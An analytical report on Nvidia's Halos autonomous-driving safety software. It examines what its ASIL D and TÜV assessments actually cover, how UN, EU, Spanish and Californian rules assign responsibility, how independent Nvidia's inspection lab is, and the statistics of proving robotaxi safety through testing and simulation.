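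Halos Core presumably depends on many such assumptions, including a correct hypervisor configuration and a suitable response when the safety microcontroller signals an error.

### Why an ASIL D operating system does not rate the driving model

In its robotaxi post, Nvidia applies ASIL D to Halos Core, not to all of Halos OS, so the rating does not cover planning errors by the driving model, such as an illegal right turn on red.

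Engineers also cannot simply apply the ASIL D methods to the model. For ordinary software, these methods include measuring whether tests have exercised every decision in the code. A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions, so one photograph of an empty road may run nearly all of it. The measured coverage would then be nearly complete, but the test would not show whether the network recognises a cyclist, which depends on the numbers it learned in training.

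Nvidia writes in its safety report that a functionally safe system "must also be designed and tested to be performant" under ISO 21448.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, WP.29, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules, adopted two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two because countries approve cars in different ways. The UN Regulation is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, and these countries generally recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, but a country must write it into its own law before it applies there.

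The UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect around the end of January 2027. Autonomous Vehicle International had instead reported that it would take effect in around a month.

The regulation mainly requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, write a safety case, and monitor and report on its cars after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, the Japanese co-chair said that the two texts rely more on these requirements than on strict tests with pass/fail limits. The law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also notes that the Global Technical Regulation has no single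 performance threshold.

Some of the documentation would fill gaps in what Nvidia has published about Halos. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment that requires the manufacturer to describe how the driving system responds to failures, including its fallback operation, redundancy and diversity. But this information would go to an assessor, and the public might never see it.

### Munich and Madrid

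The EU already has its own rules for approving driverless cars, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The manufacturer applies for approval of the driving system, and an approval authority, or a technical service working for that authority, assesses the application. The manufacturer must describe the software architecture, the ODD, the fallback strategy and its own tests, and state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

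The rules separate functional safety from operational safety. Functional safety concerns malfunctions, as in ISO 26262. Operational safety concerns bad decisions and covers missed detections, fog, low sun and foreseeable misuse, much like ISO 21448. An ASIL D certificate for Halos Core could support the manufacturer's case for functional safety, but it would contribute little to the case for operational safety.

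The EU also limits what remote staff may do after a car has stopped. They may ask it to move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h, but the driving system must do the driving. A robotaxi that has stopped in a traffic lane therefore needs enough working software to move itself.

Nvidia's legal role as a supplier is mostly indirect. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the manufacturer to make arrangements with its suppliers so that its safety management system meets the rules. These can include contracts, clear interfaces or a quality management system. A carmaker using Halos OS would need Nvidia's evidence and list of assumptions, but couldn't transfer its own duty to Nvidia.

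The EU also restricts large fleets through its small-series scheme, which allows no more than 1,500 registrations a year for each driverless vehicle type. The European Commission (2025) planned to lift this cap for valet parking first and for other uses by 2026, but the amendment of March 2026 lifted it only for valet parking. The European Commission (2026) called the cap the biggest remaining barrier, although the cap was far above the number of driverless cars then in use.

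EU approval covers the vehicle, while member states decide whether and how it may operate. Germany's 2021 law requires approval of the area where a driverless car will run. The car's keeper must maintain it and provide a "technical supervisor", who can switch the system off remotely or authorise a manoeuvre that the car proposes. *Uber to begin testing autonomous robotaxis in Munich* (Müller, 2026) reported that Uber's planned robotaxis still needed regulatory approval.

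In September 2026, Spain's traffic authority, the DGT, gave Uber, the Chinese developer WeRide and the fleet operator AVOMO the country's first national permit for Level 4 passenger vehicles. According to The Next Web's *Spain gives WeRide and Uber its first permit*, the companies may use 20 supervised cars for testing and mapping in the Madrid region, and they expected to carry paying passengers by the end of the year. The DGT's *Listado documentación para solicitudes de autorización pruebas Programa ES-AV* requires applicants to identify every vehicle by its chassis number and name a person in charge of the tests. The permit illustrates the Spanish procedure, but it is not a European type approval or evidence about Halos OS.

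### Los Angeles and San Francisco

In the United States, the carmaker certifies that its vehicle meets federal safety standards, and no federal authority has to approve the design before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order recalls afterwards. The existing standards cover parts such as brakes and airbags, and a car can meet them without anyone assessing how well its software drives.

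The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to write a safety case. The bill, which a House panel advanced in February, would also override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected in his testimony that the draft would allow commercial use without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities" (Brooks, 2026). He also told the hearing that manufacturers would not have to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reports. A separate bill on commercial vehicles would also require a safety case, but Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* notes that it would not cover most robotaxis.

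California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its own, stricter rules in April and is phasing some of them in. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before applying for commercial deployment. A passenger car needs 50,000 test miles in each testing stage.

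These 100,000 miles are weak statistical evidence. At an average of 20 mph, they amount to 5,000 hours of driving. Topan and colleagues put the human fatality rate at one death per 1 million to 10 million hours. A system that caused a death every 50,000 hours on average would be at least 20 times worse, but it would still have about a 90 per cent chance of completing the test miles without a death.

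California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* says the safety case must demonstrate functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety, following "relevant standards and best practices". The first four correspond closely to ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/SAE 21434. The DMV can ask outside experts to review the case.

Applicants with Level 4 cars must also report collisions, hard braking and immobilisations from the previous 12 months. These reports could reveal an overcautious safety monitor, which might cause few collisions but many needless stops. The manufacturer must certify that the car can't drive itself outside its declared ODD. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists seven kinds of later change that require a modified permit, with more test miles and an updated safety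 case.

California law also counts a company as the manufacturer if it installs self-driving technology in a finished vehicle. Either the carmaker or the company that converts the car could therefore be the applicant for a car with Halos OS. Nvidia would have to apply only if it took on one of these roles. If the robotaxi makes an illegal right turn on red, the police can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. A company that charges passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

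| Place | Nvidia as component supplier | Carmaker or other manufacturer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation, once in force | Supplies evidence | Makes the safety case and monitors the cars | Follows national rules |
| Munich | Supplies evidence under its arrangements with the manufacturer | Obtains vehicle approval | Needs an approved area; the keeper provides technical supervision |
| Madrid | As in Munich | Obtains vehicle approval for regular sale | May apply jointly for a test permit |
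| Los Angeles and San Francisco | No separate permit for supplying a part | Certifies the car under federal rules; makes the safety case to the DMV | Needs permission to charge passengers |

One company can fill more than one of these roles, and a company that doesn't have to make the safety case may still be liable after a crash. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Under it, someone injured by a defective component may have a claim against its supplier as well as the carmaker.

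### Whether the standards suit end-to-end models

In 2017, the software researchers Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end machine learning, because the standard is written for systems that engineers can divide into a stable hierarchy of components, each with its own function. Pavone made a similar point about end-to-end driving when Nvidia launched Halos.

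The newer standards and regulations don't require such a hierarchy. A manufacturer can build its safety case on tests of the whole model, limits on where the car drives, and independent checks on its path. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy there, welcomed the UN regulation's "technology neutral" approach. He was speaking about automated driving in general, but this neutrality lets an end-to-end model qualify. A rule that required a readable list of detected objects would exclude some models without showing that the others were safer.

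In a learned model, a malfunction is hard to distinguish from a performance limit. The EU defines a malfunction as a failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". If a classical planner turns on red, engineers can compare its code with the written rule. If an end-to-end model does the same, they may have a design intent for the whole car but none for the internal numbers that produced the turn. Correcting the model by retraining can also change how it drives in other scenes, so engineers may have to repeat much of the safety case.

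Safety cases also depend on the people who write and review them. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Carmakers could make the same mistake with a driving model that has performed well in demonstrations. Independent reviewers help only if they have enough time, expertise and access to challenge the argument.

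Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the UN texts a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" in the federation's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). That seems right, especially for end-to-end models. The present standards make someone responsible for the safety argument and help expose missing evidence, but they leave assessors considerable room to decide how much evidence is enough. The UN's experts are writing guidance to make those decisions more consistent. It was still a draft when they adopted the regulations in June, with a revised version due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

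## What outside assessors have certified

Two German testing companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, carried out nearly all the outside assessments that Nvidia has named for its driving technology. Most of the results concern the Orin chip, its software, or how Nvidia organises its work. Level 4 cars with Halos OS use the newer Thor chip and newer software, which have far fewer published results.

A certificate is an assessor's formal statement that a product or process meets a standard. An assessment ends in a report, which may cover only one part or stage of the work. In a concept review, the assessor judges from the design alone whether the product could meet the standard if the developers implement the design properly.

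Nvidia doesn't always keep these apart when it counts them. When it launched Halos in March 2025, Nvidia claimed more than 30 "safety and cybersecurity certificates". In its Linux talk that December, Nvidia used the same figure for "certificates and assessment reports". It has named far fewer than 30 in public:

| Subject | Hardware | Assessor and standard | Made public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
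| DRIVE OS 5.2 | Xavier, the chip before Orin | TÜV SÜD, ISO 26262 ASIL B | Before version 6.0 | Certificate |
| Core development processes | None | TÜV SÜD, ISO 26262 ASIL D | April 2023 | Process certificate |
| Orin chip | Orin | TÜV SÜD, ISO 26262 (ASIL D for design mistakes, ASIL B for random faults) | By 2025 | Concept and product assessments |
| Orin circuit board, and the board and chip together | Orin | TÜV SÜD, ISO 26262 ASIL D | By 2025 | Concept assessments |
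| Cybersecurity processes | None | TÜV SÜD, ISO/SAE 21434 | January 2025 | Process certificate |
| Generic parts of Nvidia's Level 2 driving system | Not stated | TÜV Rheinland, UN rules on complex electronic systems | January 2025 | Assessment |
| DriveOS 6.0 | Orin | TÜV SÜD, ISO 26262 ASIL D | By May 2025 | Certificate |
| Linux for Safety | No finished product | TÜV SÜD, ISO 26262 ASIL B | December 2025 | Concept review |
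| Plans for the Level 4 system | Hyperion 10, with two Thor chips | TÜV Rheinland, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | 2026 | Assessment of plans |

The full reports don't seem to be public. Outsiders know the results from Nvidia's summaries and a few quotations from the assessors, and these rarely include the conditions attached to a result.

### DriveOS 6.0 and the Orin chip

TÜV SÜD had already certified an earlier version of the operating system, DRIVE OS 5.2, to ASIL B, according to Burke's post *Safe Travels* on Nvidia's blog. Version 6.0 reached ASIL D, two levels higher.

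Nvidia advertised the ASIL D result up to four months before the certificate existed. In a press release of January 6, 2025, Nvidia wrote that DriveOS 6.0 "conforms to" ASIL D, "pending certification release". Martin Webhofer, who heads TÜV SÜD's rail subsidiary, used almost the same words in Nvidia's post about the launch of its inspection lab, adding "pending final certification activities". By May, Nvidia wrote in its product brief that TÜV SÜD had certified the system. Similar wording about Halos Core therefore doesn't establish that it has a certificate.

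The certificate covers only the QNX configurations. According to Nvidia's safety report, TÜV SÜD assessed the underlying hardware less fully. It assessed both the concept and the finished product for the Orin chip, but only the concept for the circuit board and for the board and chip together.

To certify a company's process, an assessor checks that the company has suitable procedures and follows them. Nvidia's *Driving Toward a Safer Future* explains that ISO 26262 is based on a safety lifecycle, which begins with planning, analysis and design. A process certificate isn't tied to one chip, so while it remains valid it can support later products such as Thor. But engineers can follow good procedures and still produce a faulty product, and the cybersecurity certificate doesn't establish that any particular car can resist an attack.

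### Whether the certificate covers Halos Core on Thor

In its robotaxi post of June 2026, Nvidia describes Halos Core as both "certified to automotive safety standards" and "compliant with ISO 26262 ASIL D". The post does not name an assessor, certificate, version or chip. It also lists "a safety-certifiable operating system" among the things a robotaxi needs.

"Certifiable" means that a product could pass an assessment. "Compliant" means that someone, possibly the manufacturer, has concluded that it meets the standard. ISO 26262 doesn't require an outside certificate even at ASIL D, because a sufficiently independent team within the same company may carry out the assessment. "Certified" normally means that an outside body has issued a certificate.

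Nvidia mostly uses the weaker words to describe Thor. The slides for the Thor developer kit describe DriveOS as "ISO 26262 safety certifiable", and Nvidia wrote that Thor "has been developed for" the standard when it announced the kit's general availability. Nvidia's *Take It for a Spin* makes a slightly stronger claim, that Thor "meets" the industry's requirements for functional safety and cybersecurity. None of these texts mentions a certificate for the chip.

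A slide in the December 2025 Linux talk lists a TÜV safety assessment for a chip and reference board but doesn't name the chip. The talk also gives Nvidia's count of 21 billion safety-assessed transistors, which is about the number on an Orin, while Thor has several times as many. The slide therefore probably refers to the Orin results in the table.

Nvidia may mean "certified" literally. It had more than a year after the DriveOS 6.0 certificate to obtain one for the successor, and it also describes Halos Core as "audited, documented and proven to behave predictably under fault conditions". It may have a certificate but have left the number out of its blog post.

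The evidence against this seems stronger. Nvidia named TÜV SÜD when DriveOS 6.0 was close to certification, and would have had good reason to do so again. Its document on Thor's safety software still listed some functions as planned, including support for boards with two Thors. On its safety page, as of November 2026, Nvidia described Halos as "built on TÜV SÜD–certified development processes", which is a claim about how its engineers work. Most likely, the ASIL D certificate covers DriveOS 6.0 on Orin, and Nvidia calls Halos Core certified because it was developed from that version.

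A certificate doesn't pass automatically from one version to the next. The hypervisor's isolation depends on the chip's memory hardware, and the error reports depend on its safety island. Thor has new processor cores and a new type of GPU, so an assessor would have to reassess every argument that relies on the old ones. But Nvidia can identify what changed, reuse the evidence for the rest and ask TÜV SÜD to examine the changes.

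Even a certificate for Halos Core on a single Thor would not cover the two-chip configuration that Level 4 cars use. Nvidia has published no results from outside assessors on how one Thor takes over from the other.

### TÜV Rheinland's assessment of the Level 4 plans

TÜV Rheinland's first assessment covered driver assistance. In the lab's launch post, the company's Dominik Strixner limited his praise to "the generic, non-OEM-specific parts of the SAE level 2" system. The assessment therefore left out anything a carmaker (OEM) adds, and it covered a system that relies on a human driver as backup. An Nvidia product page calls the company's perception and planning stack "safety-certified." That claim may rest partly on this result, but Nvidia describes the result as an assessment, not a certificate.

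Of the outside assessments, the second comes closest to covering Halos at Level 4. According to Topan and colleagues, TÜV Rheinland independently assessed "safety management planning" for Nvidia's Level 4 driving system on Hyperion 10. TÜV Rheinland compared Nvidia's plans for functional safety, SOTIF and AI safety with the three relevant standards. It also examined Nvidia's strategy for verifying that it built the system correctly and validating that the system is safe in use.

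A safety management plan sets out who is responsible for each analysis, when it is due and who reviews it. An assessor can approve a plan for testing left turns with hidden cyclists before anyone has run the tests. Topan and colleagues report that Nvidia "demonstrated relevant competencies" for the work. They don't report a collision rate, a missed-detection rate or any other measure of how the car drives, and the assessment as they describe it wasn't meant to produce one.

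The assessment is still useful because gaps in a plan cost far less to fix early than once a fleet is on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 was also only about a year old, so few companies can have had an outsider review their plans against it. However, TÜV Rheinland also helped Nvidia develop evaluation workflows. Testing companies often do both kinds of work, and nothing suggests the assessment was improper, but a reader would want to know whether the same people did both.

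### TÜV SÜD's opinion on Linux

In slides from December 2025, Nvidia quotes TÜV SÜD's technical report on the Linux concept at unusual length, which makes this result the easiest to judge. TÜV SÜD concluded that the approach is "in principle able to fulfil" the requirements for ASIL B. It called the planned processes "generally suitable" and kept a list of open points.

The main reservation is that TÜV SÜD couldn't check whether there is a monitor for every type of interference, which the safety argument requires. It wrote that the analyses needed to claim that the monitors are complete "have not yet been conducted". Nvidia still had to demonstrate in a later phase that the measures work, and TÜV SÜD had to verify the result.

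No result from that later phase seems to be public. In May 2025, Nvidia's product brief listed Linux for Safety as a "future offering". In the December talk, the company announced that it had joined ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on Linux in safety-critical systems, partly to work towards ASIL D. A successful review would bring Linux to ASIL B, so functions that need ASIL D would still have to run on something else.

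### The certificates underneath and competition with QNX

At present, DriveOS mostly uses QNX as its operating system. QNX's *Accelerate Certification* states that TÜV Rheinland has certified QNX's safety operating system and hypervisor up to ASIL D. Nvidia combined that operating system with its own hypervisor, drivers and GPU software, and TÜV SÜD certified the combination as DriveOS 6.0. A carmaker then has to make the safety case for the whole vehicle.

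Each certificate applies to a safety element out of context, so it holds only if the company that integrates the element meets the certificate's assumptions. QNX's certificate, for example, can't cover an error in Nvidia's hypervisor.

*NVIDIA DRIVE Hyperion Gathers Momentum* (2026), a commentary on the launch by the analyst firm TechInsights, calls the development of Halos into production-ready software "more consequential" than the new carmakers on Nvidia's list. It also treats the certification chain as a guide to the real competition in automotive safety software.

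Public evidence suggests that QNX is at least as much a supplier to Nvidia as a competitor. Nvidia's slides show that it includes QNX with the Thor developer kit. *QNX expands NVIDIA tie-up for safety-critical edge AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the two companies were combining QNX's latest safety system with Nvidia's Halos software for robots and medical devices. But QNX also sells to Nvidia's competitors. The driving-software company Momenta and the chipmaker Xheart chose QNX for a platform based on Xheart's X7 chip, according to AutoTechInsight's *Momenta and Xheart select QNX OS for Safety for autonomous driving platform*.

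A carmaker can therefore buy an operating system with an ASIL D certificate without buying anything from Nvidia. Nvidia mainly adds certified support for running neural networks on its GPUs. If its Linux project succeeds, Nvidia will depend less on QNX for functions up to ASIL B, which may be one reason it is spending so much on the project.

### What the Halos inspection lab does

Nvidia's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab checks how well sensor makers and other suppliers fit their products into this chain. ANAB, the American accreditation body, accredited the lab on January 2, 2025 under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection organisations. The accreditation means that ANAB found the lab competent to inspect, but it does not certify any product, including Nvidia's own.

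Nvidia's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* describes the inspection procedure. At a first meeting, the lab gives the customer its checklists. A series of audits follows, each ending with a written list of open points, and finally the lab issues an inspection report and a certificate. If a company made a lidar for Hyperion, for example, the lab would check the design documents to see whether the sensor's driver software reports faults as Nvidia's safety manual requires. If the documents didn't show this, the lab would list it as an open point, and the company would have to supply better evidence or change the design.

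ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) lists "review of documentation" as the method for every type of inspection in its June 2025 scope. When Nvidia opened the lab, it expected to add testing, but that scope doesn't include any. Inspectors can review the report of a lidar test in fog, for example, but the accreditation doesn't cover running the test.

For functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity, ANAB lists Nvidia's own manuals and requirements, which are based on the ISO standards, as the criteria. For AI safety and the UN regulations, the inspectors work directly from the published standards and rules. Much of the lab's work is therefore checking whether a partner has followed Nvidia's instructions. This is worth doing because Nvidia's certificates depend on assumptions that partners have to fulfil. But if a requirement in the manual is too weak, a partner can pass the inspection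 with an unsafe car.

The lab labels a product "Halos Certified" when it passes inspection. Nvidia states that the label covers only the product and requirements inspected, and that final certification by an outside agency "remains a separate assessment". A sensor with this label has passed a document review by Nvidia, but readers could easily mistake the label for an outside certification like TÜV SÜD's for DriveOS 6.0.

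Continental and Sony's American semiconductor business were the first members. The lidar maker AEye joined in March 2026, according to AutoConnectedCar's *NVIDIA Autonomous News* (2026). GGBA, an agency that promotes business in western Switzerland, reported that the lab included more than 40 companies by that summer. They include certification bodies as well as manufacturers, and membership doesn't mean that a company has passed an inspection. ANAB (2025) has also extended the lab's scope beyond cars to factory, robotics and farm machinery.

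### Nvidia as inspector on its own platform

Nvidia profits when partners build on its platform, so it has a reason to let their products pass. ANAB reflects this in its classification of the lab, which it has listed as a "Type C (second party)" body since the first *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020:2012* (2025).

Under the 2012 edition of the standard, a Type A body must be independent of everyone who designs, makes, sells or uses the items it inspects. A Type B body inspects only for the organisation it belongs to. A Type C body may belong to a company with a stake in the items and may also inspect for outside customers, but it needs safeguards that separate inspection from the company's other work. In general, nobody may inspect an item they helped to design or make.

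All three types must be impartial, which means judging objectively and looking for pressures that could distort their judgement. ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), guidance from the international association of accreditation bodies, includes a sample format for analysing such risks. Nvidia can therefore fairly claim that its inspections are impartial if the safeguards work. Its description of the lab as "independent" is harder to defend, because ANAB classes the lab as second-party. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026), a notice from ANAB's parent organisation, also uses the word for the lab and has "Independent Assurance" in its headline.

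The safeguards matter most where Nvidia also helps its customers. 杨 writes in *英伟达发布Halos软件，加速人形机器人商业化安全认证*, a Chinese report on the robotics programme, that Nvidia's engineers carry out preliminary checks and help with engineering changes if necessary. An engineer who inspected a fix they had suggested would have the kind of conflict of interest the rules are meant to prevent. Separate teams would avoid this, but Nvidia doesn't seem to have published how it divides the work. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in certification, which Liang (2026), in *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*, sees as a way for the company to become the entry point to the robotics market.

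There are also good arguments for letting Nvidia inspect its partners' products itself. It knows its own manuals better than any outsider, and a certifier would probably have to ask it about many details. Nvidia would also suffer if a badly integrated sensor caused a crash on its platform. A competent second-party inspection seems a reasonable way to check whether a partner's product meets Nvidia's requirements, but it is much weaker evidence that those requirements are sufficient or that the finished car is safe.

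Certifiers may use the lab's reports, within limits. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, says that certification is a third-party activity, but a certifier may give some of the evaluation to a body that isn't independent, such as a client's own test laboratory. The certifier has to show that this body meets the independence requirements of the relevant standard. For example, a testing company might accept the lab's finding that a lidar driver follows the DriveOS manual, check a sample, and evaluate the rest of the vehicle itself.

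Nvidia's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2026) includes supportive statements about the lab from TÜV Rheinland, UL Solutions and CertX. These show that the certifiers are willing to read the lab's reports, but not how much they would rely on them. Nvidia also says that 80 countries recognise ANAB under what it calls an international treaty, which is actually an arrangement between accreditation bodies. The arrangement concerns the inspector's competence and doesn't oblige a vehicle authority in any of those countries to approve a car.

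The accreditation expires on January 2, 2027 unless ANAB renews it, and the standard has since changed. NATA's *Specific Accreditation Guidance ISO IEC 17020 2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), written for Australian inspection bodies, rates the change to the independence clause as major. The new edition has only two categories, Type A and "non-A", according to iTeh Standards' *FprEN ISO/IEC 17020*. Nvidia's lab would presumably become "non-A", which would make its lack of full independence clearer.

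### What no published audit covers

No outside body has published a result on the Halos SDK middleware, the rules in Halos Applications, or the step in which the software chooses between the driving model's path and the fallback plan.

Alpamayo and the smaller model that goes into the car also have no published outside assessment. TÜV Rheinland's assessment of Nvidia's plans doesn't apply to the plans of a partner that brings its own driving model, as in Nissan's cars with Wayve. No published audit covers a complete Level 4 vehicle on Hyperion.

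Some of these gaps exist because nobody can assess a finished robotaxi before a manufacturer has built it. Others may be covered by unpublished assessments, since carmakers and their suppliers usually keep the reports confidential. But a city deciding whether to welcome these cars, or a passenger deciding whether to ride in one, has only the published results, and none of those includes a test of whether the software would stop an illegal right turn on red.

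## How Halos SAFE builds a statistical case

Halos SAFE is meant to produce evidence of how often a car with Halos OS makes a dangerous mistake, which none of the published audits measures. The most detailed public account of the method is still the technical brief by Topan and colleagues, which uses the framework's earlier name, SEF.

The target in the brief, no more than one fatal failure per 10 million to 100 million hours, is about ten times stricter than the human fatality rate. This margin allows for impaired human drivers and other uncertainties. Topan and colleagues acknowledge that its size is open to debate, but with a smaller margin the target would still be very hard to demonstrate.

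### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails at a steady average rate of once every M hours. The probability that it drives T hours without failing is:

P(no failures) = e^(−T/M)

The test should be long enough to expose a car that falls short of the target. At 95 per cent confidence, a car that fails exactly as often as the target allows should have only a 5 per cent chance of finishing the test without a failure. That chance is e^(−T/M), where T is the length of the test and M is the target average interval between failures. Setting it to 0.05 gives T = M × ln 20, or about 3M, which statisticians call the rule of three.

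The car has to drive 60,000 hours without a failure to show that it meets a target of one failure per 20,000 hours, and 300 million hours for a target of one per 100 million. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night covers 8.76 million hours a year, so it would need about 34 years to reach 300 million. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock similarly calculated that test fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years, and concluded that test-driving alone can't demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

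Each failure increases the test hours needed to demonstrate the 20,000-hour target, from 60,000 with no failures to about 95,000 with one and about 126,000 with two. Even a car that averages 60,000 hours between failures, three times the target, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing the 60,000-hour test without one. Developers therefore need either a car much better than the target or a much longer test.

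The probability that the car meets the target depends on both the test result and what engineers had reason to believe beforehand, so it is not the same as the 95 per cent figure. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, makes this point about road testing in general and adds that strong claims remain hard to prove. For example, suppose a car fails on average either once every 20,000 hours or once every 200,000, and it has just driven 60,000 hours without a failure. If engineers had considered the two rates equally likely, the probability that the car has the lower rate is now 94 per cent. If earlier analysis had given the lower rate only a 10 per cent chance, the probability is now 62 per cent. Design reviews and fault analysis therefore matter even with a large test fleet.

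### Targets that engineers can test

Topan and colleagues split the safety argument into narrower requirements, and give four examples:

| Requirement | Level | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking works when the car turns across the path of an oncoming car | 2 | Pass all variations of a standard NCAP consumer safety test, plus randomly altered versions |
| The car does not brake for "ghosts" at high speed | 2 | One failure per 10,000 hours |
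| The car avoids collisions that may cause serious injury at unprotected intersections | 2++ | One traffic conflict that isn't "generally controllable" per 20,000 hours |
| The cameras make no obstacle errors that matter for a lane change | 4 | One failure per 10,000 hours |

"Level 2++" is an industry label for driver assistance that can handle city streets but still needs a driver to supervise it. At an unprotected intersection, the car has to cross or join traffic that no signal stops.

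The targets are illustrative, and Nvidia hasn't said that any product has to meet them. Only the last row concerns Level 4, and it covers only one kind of camera error. To reach the fatality target, the rest of the system would have to keep nearly all of these errors from becoming fatal, despite any shared blind spots. The brief has no calculation connecting the example targets to the fatality target, and a real safety case would need one.

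### An intersection requirement from start to finish

The framework has three parts. "Process governance" manages the requirements and the results, the "data foundation" prepares recorded drives, and the "simulation core" runs and analyses the tests. Much of the work takes place in Halos Infra, the cloud layer of Halos OS. Nvidia says Halos Infra runs on DGX computers for training, OVX computers for simulation, and the AGX computers that go into cars.

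For the intersection requirement, engineers first analyse the ODD, looking for malfunctions, known weaknesses and surrounding conditions that could lead to a collision. They then write a requirement that states what the car must do and how certain the proof must be. A requirement such as "no more than one serious conflict per 20,000 hours, with 95 per cent confidence" lets the test team work out how much data to collect, whereas "the car shall turn safely" would be too vague.

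The team needs 60,000 hours of driving that resembles what customers will do. Recordings with too much motorway driving can't support a claim about city intersections. According to 凤凰网, the ride-hailing company Bolt plans to start recording in Madrid in 2027, subject to approval, with Germany as a later priority. Because geography matters too, Bolt will presumably need separate recordings in Germany.

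Next, automatic tools and human annotators label the recordings by drawing boxes around other vehicles, tracing lane lines and noting the weather. Engineers have to measure what share of the labels are correct (precision) and what share of the real objects have a label (recall). Nvidia has published 1,700 hours of labelled driving, less than 3 per cent of the amount needed for this one requirement.

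The team only has to simulate the relevant parts of the 60,000 hours. Suppose the car makes two unprotected turns an hour and each takes 20 seconds. The recordings then contain 120,000 turns, which add up to about 670 hours. The team can select these turns by their labels or with Cosmos Dataset Search, an Nvidia tool that finds recordings of similar driving situations. The result still counts as 60,000 hours of evidence as long as the selection includes every relevant turn. If the search misses turns where a van blocks the view, the test will leave out some of the most dangerous cases.

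Engineers also add scenes that are too rare or dangerous to record often enough. They take ideas from published research and crash databases, then mostly modify real recordings. For the left turn with a hidden cyclist, they could change the robotaxi's speed, have the cyclist arrive half a second later or put a van in the way. Nvidia's NuRec software reconstructs a recorded scene in 3D and renders the modified version. Cosmos Transfer can add rain, snow or wildfire smoke.

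The choice of simulator depends on the requirement. To look for ghost braking, engineers can use open-loop simulation, in which the software's decisions don't affect the scene. They play recorded sensor data to the software and count how often it triggers the brakes. This takes little computing power, and it is sufficient because the trigger itself is the failure. Testing how the software handles an intersection requires closed-loop simulation, in which the scene responds to its decisions. If the simulated car turns where the real one waited, an oncoming driver would react, and the cameras would see the intersection from a different position. The result therefore depends on how realistically the simulator models other drivers and renders the camera images.

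To test some requirements, engineers connect the car's actual computer to the simulator, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. A simulation in a data centre may not reveal that the software runs too slowly on a Thor chip.

After the simulation, an automatic analyser looks for collisions of "Severity 2 or greater", which in ISO 26262 means severe injuries or worse. This doesn't quite match the target in the table, which covers conflicts that are not generally controllable. A near miss could be a conflict without being a collision. Developers have to decide which events count before the test, because a test that counted only collisions would be easier to pass.

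People then review the flagged scenes. If they confirm no failures in the 60,000 hours, the result supports the requirement at 95 per cent confidence, provided the data and the simulator are good enough. If they confirm failures, the developers can improve the software or restrict where it operates. Topan and colleagues suggest asking the driver to take over at difficult intersections. A robotaxi has no driver, so its operator would have to keep it away from those intersections.

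### Monitoring the fleet after release

Nvidia's method includes checking, once customers use the cars, whether failures are as rare as predicted and whether people drive where the developers expected. A large fleet collects this data quickly. Bolt plans to deploy at least 25,000 Lucid cars built on Hyperion. If each drove ten hours a day, they would accumulate 300 million hours in a little over three years.

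The cars would have been carrying passengers all that time, and if the true rate were one fatal failure per 10 million hours instead of one per 100 million, about 30 fatal failures would have happened. Fleet monitoring can correct a safety case later, but the case has to be good enough before the fleet starts driving. Topan and colleagues also note that collecting customers' recordings requires consent, anonymisation and compliance with regional privacy rules.

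### Comparing the simulator with the road

A collision-free simulation is useful only if the car would also have avoided a collision on the road. Topan and colleagues describe a "log-to-sim consistency check", in which engineers rerun a recorded drive in the simulator with the same vehicle build, software version and sensor inputs. Any difference between the two results measures the simulator's error. If the real car passed another vehicle at a distance of 3 metres and the simulated car passed it at 4, engineers have to find out why or allow for the difference.

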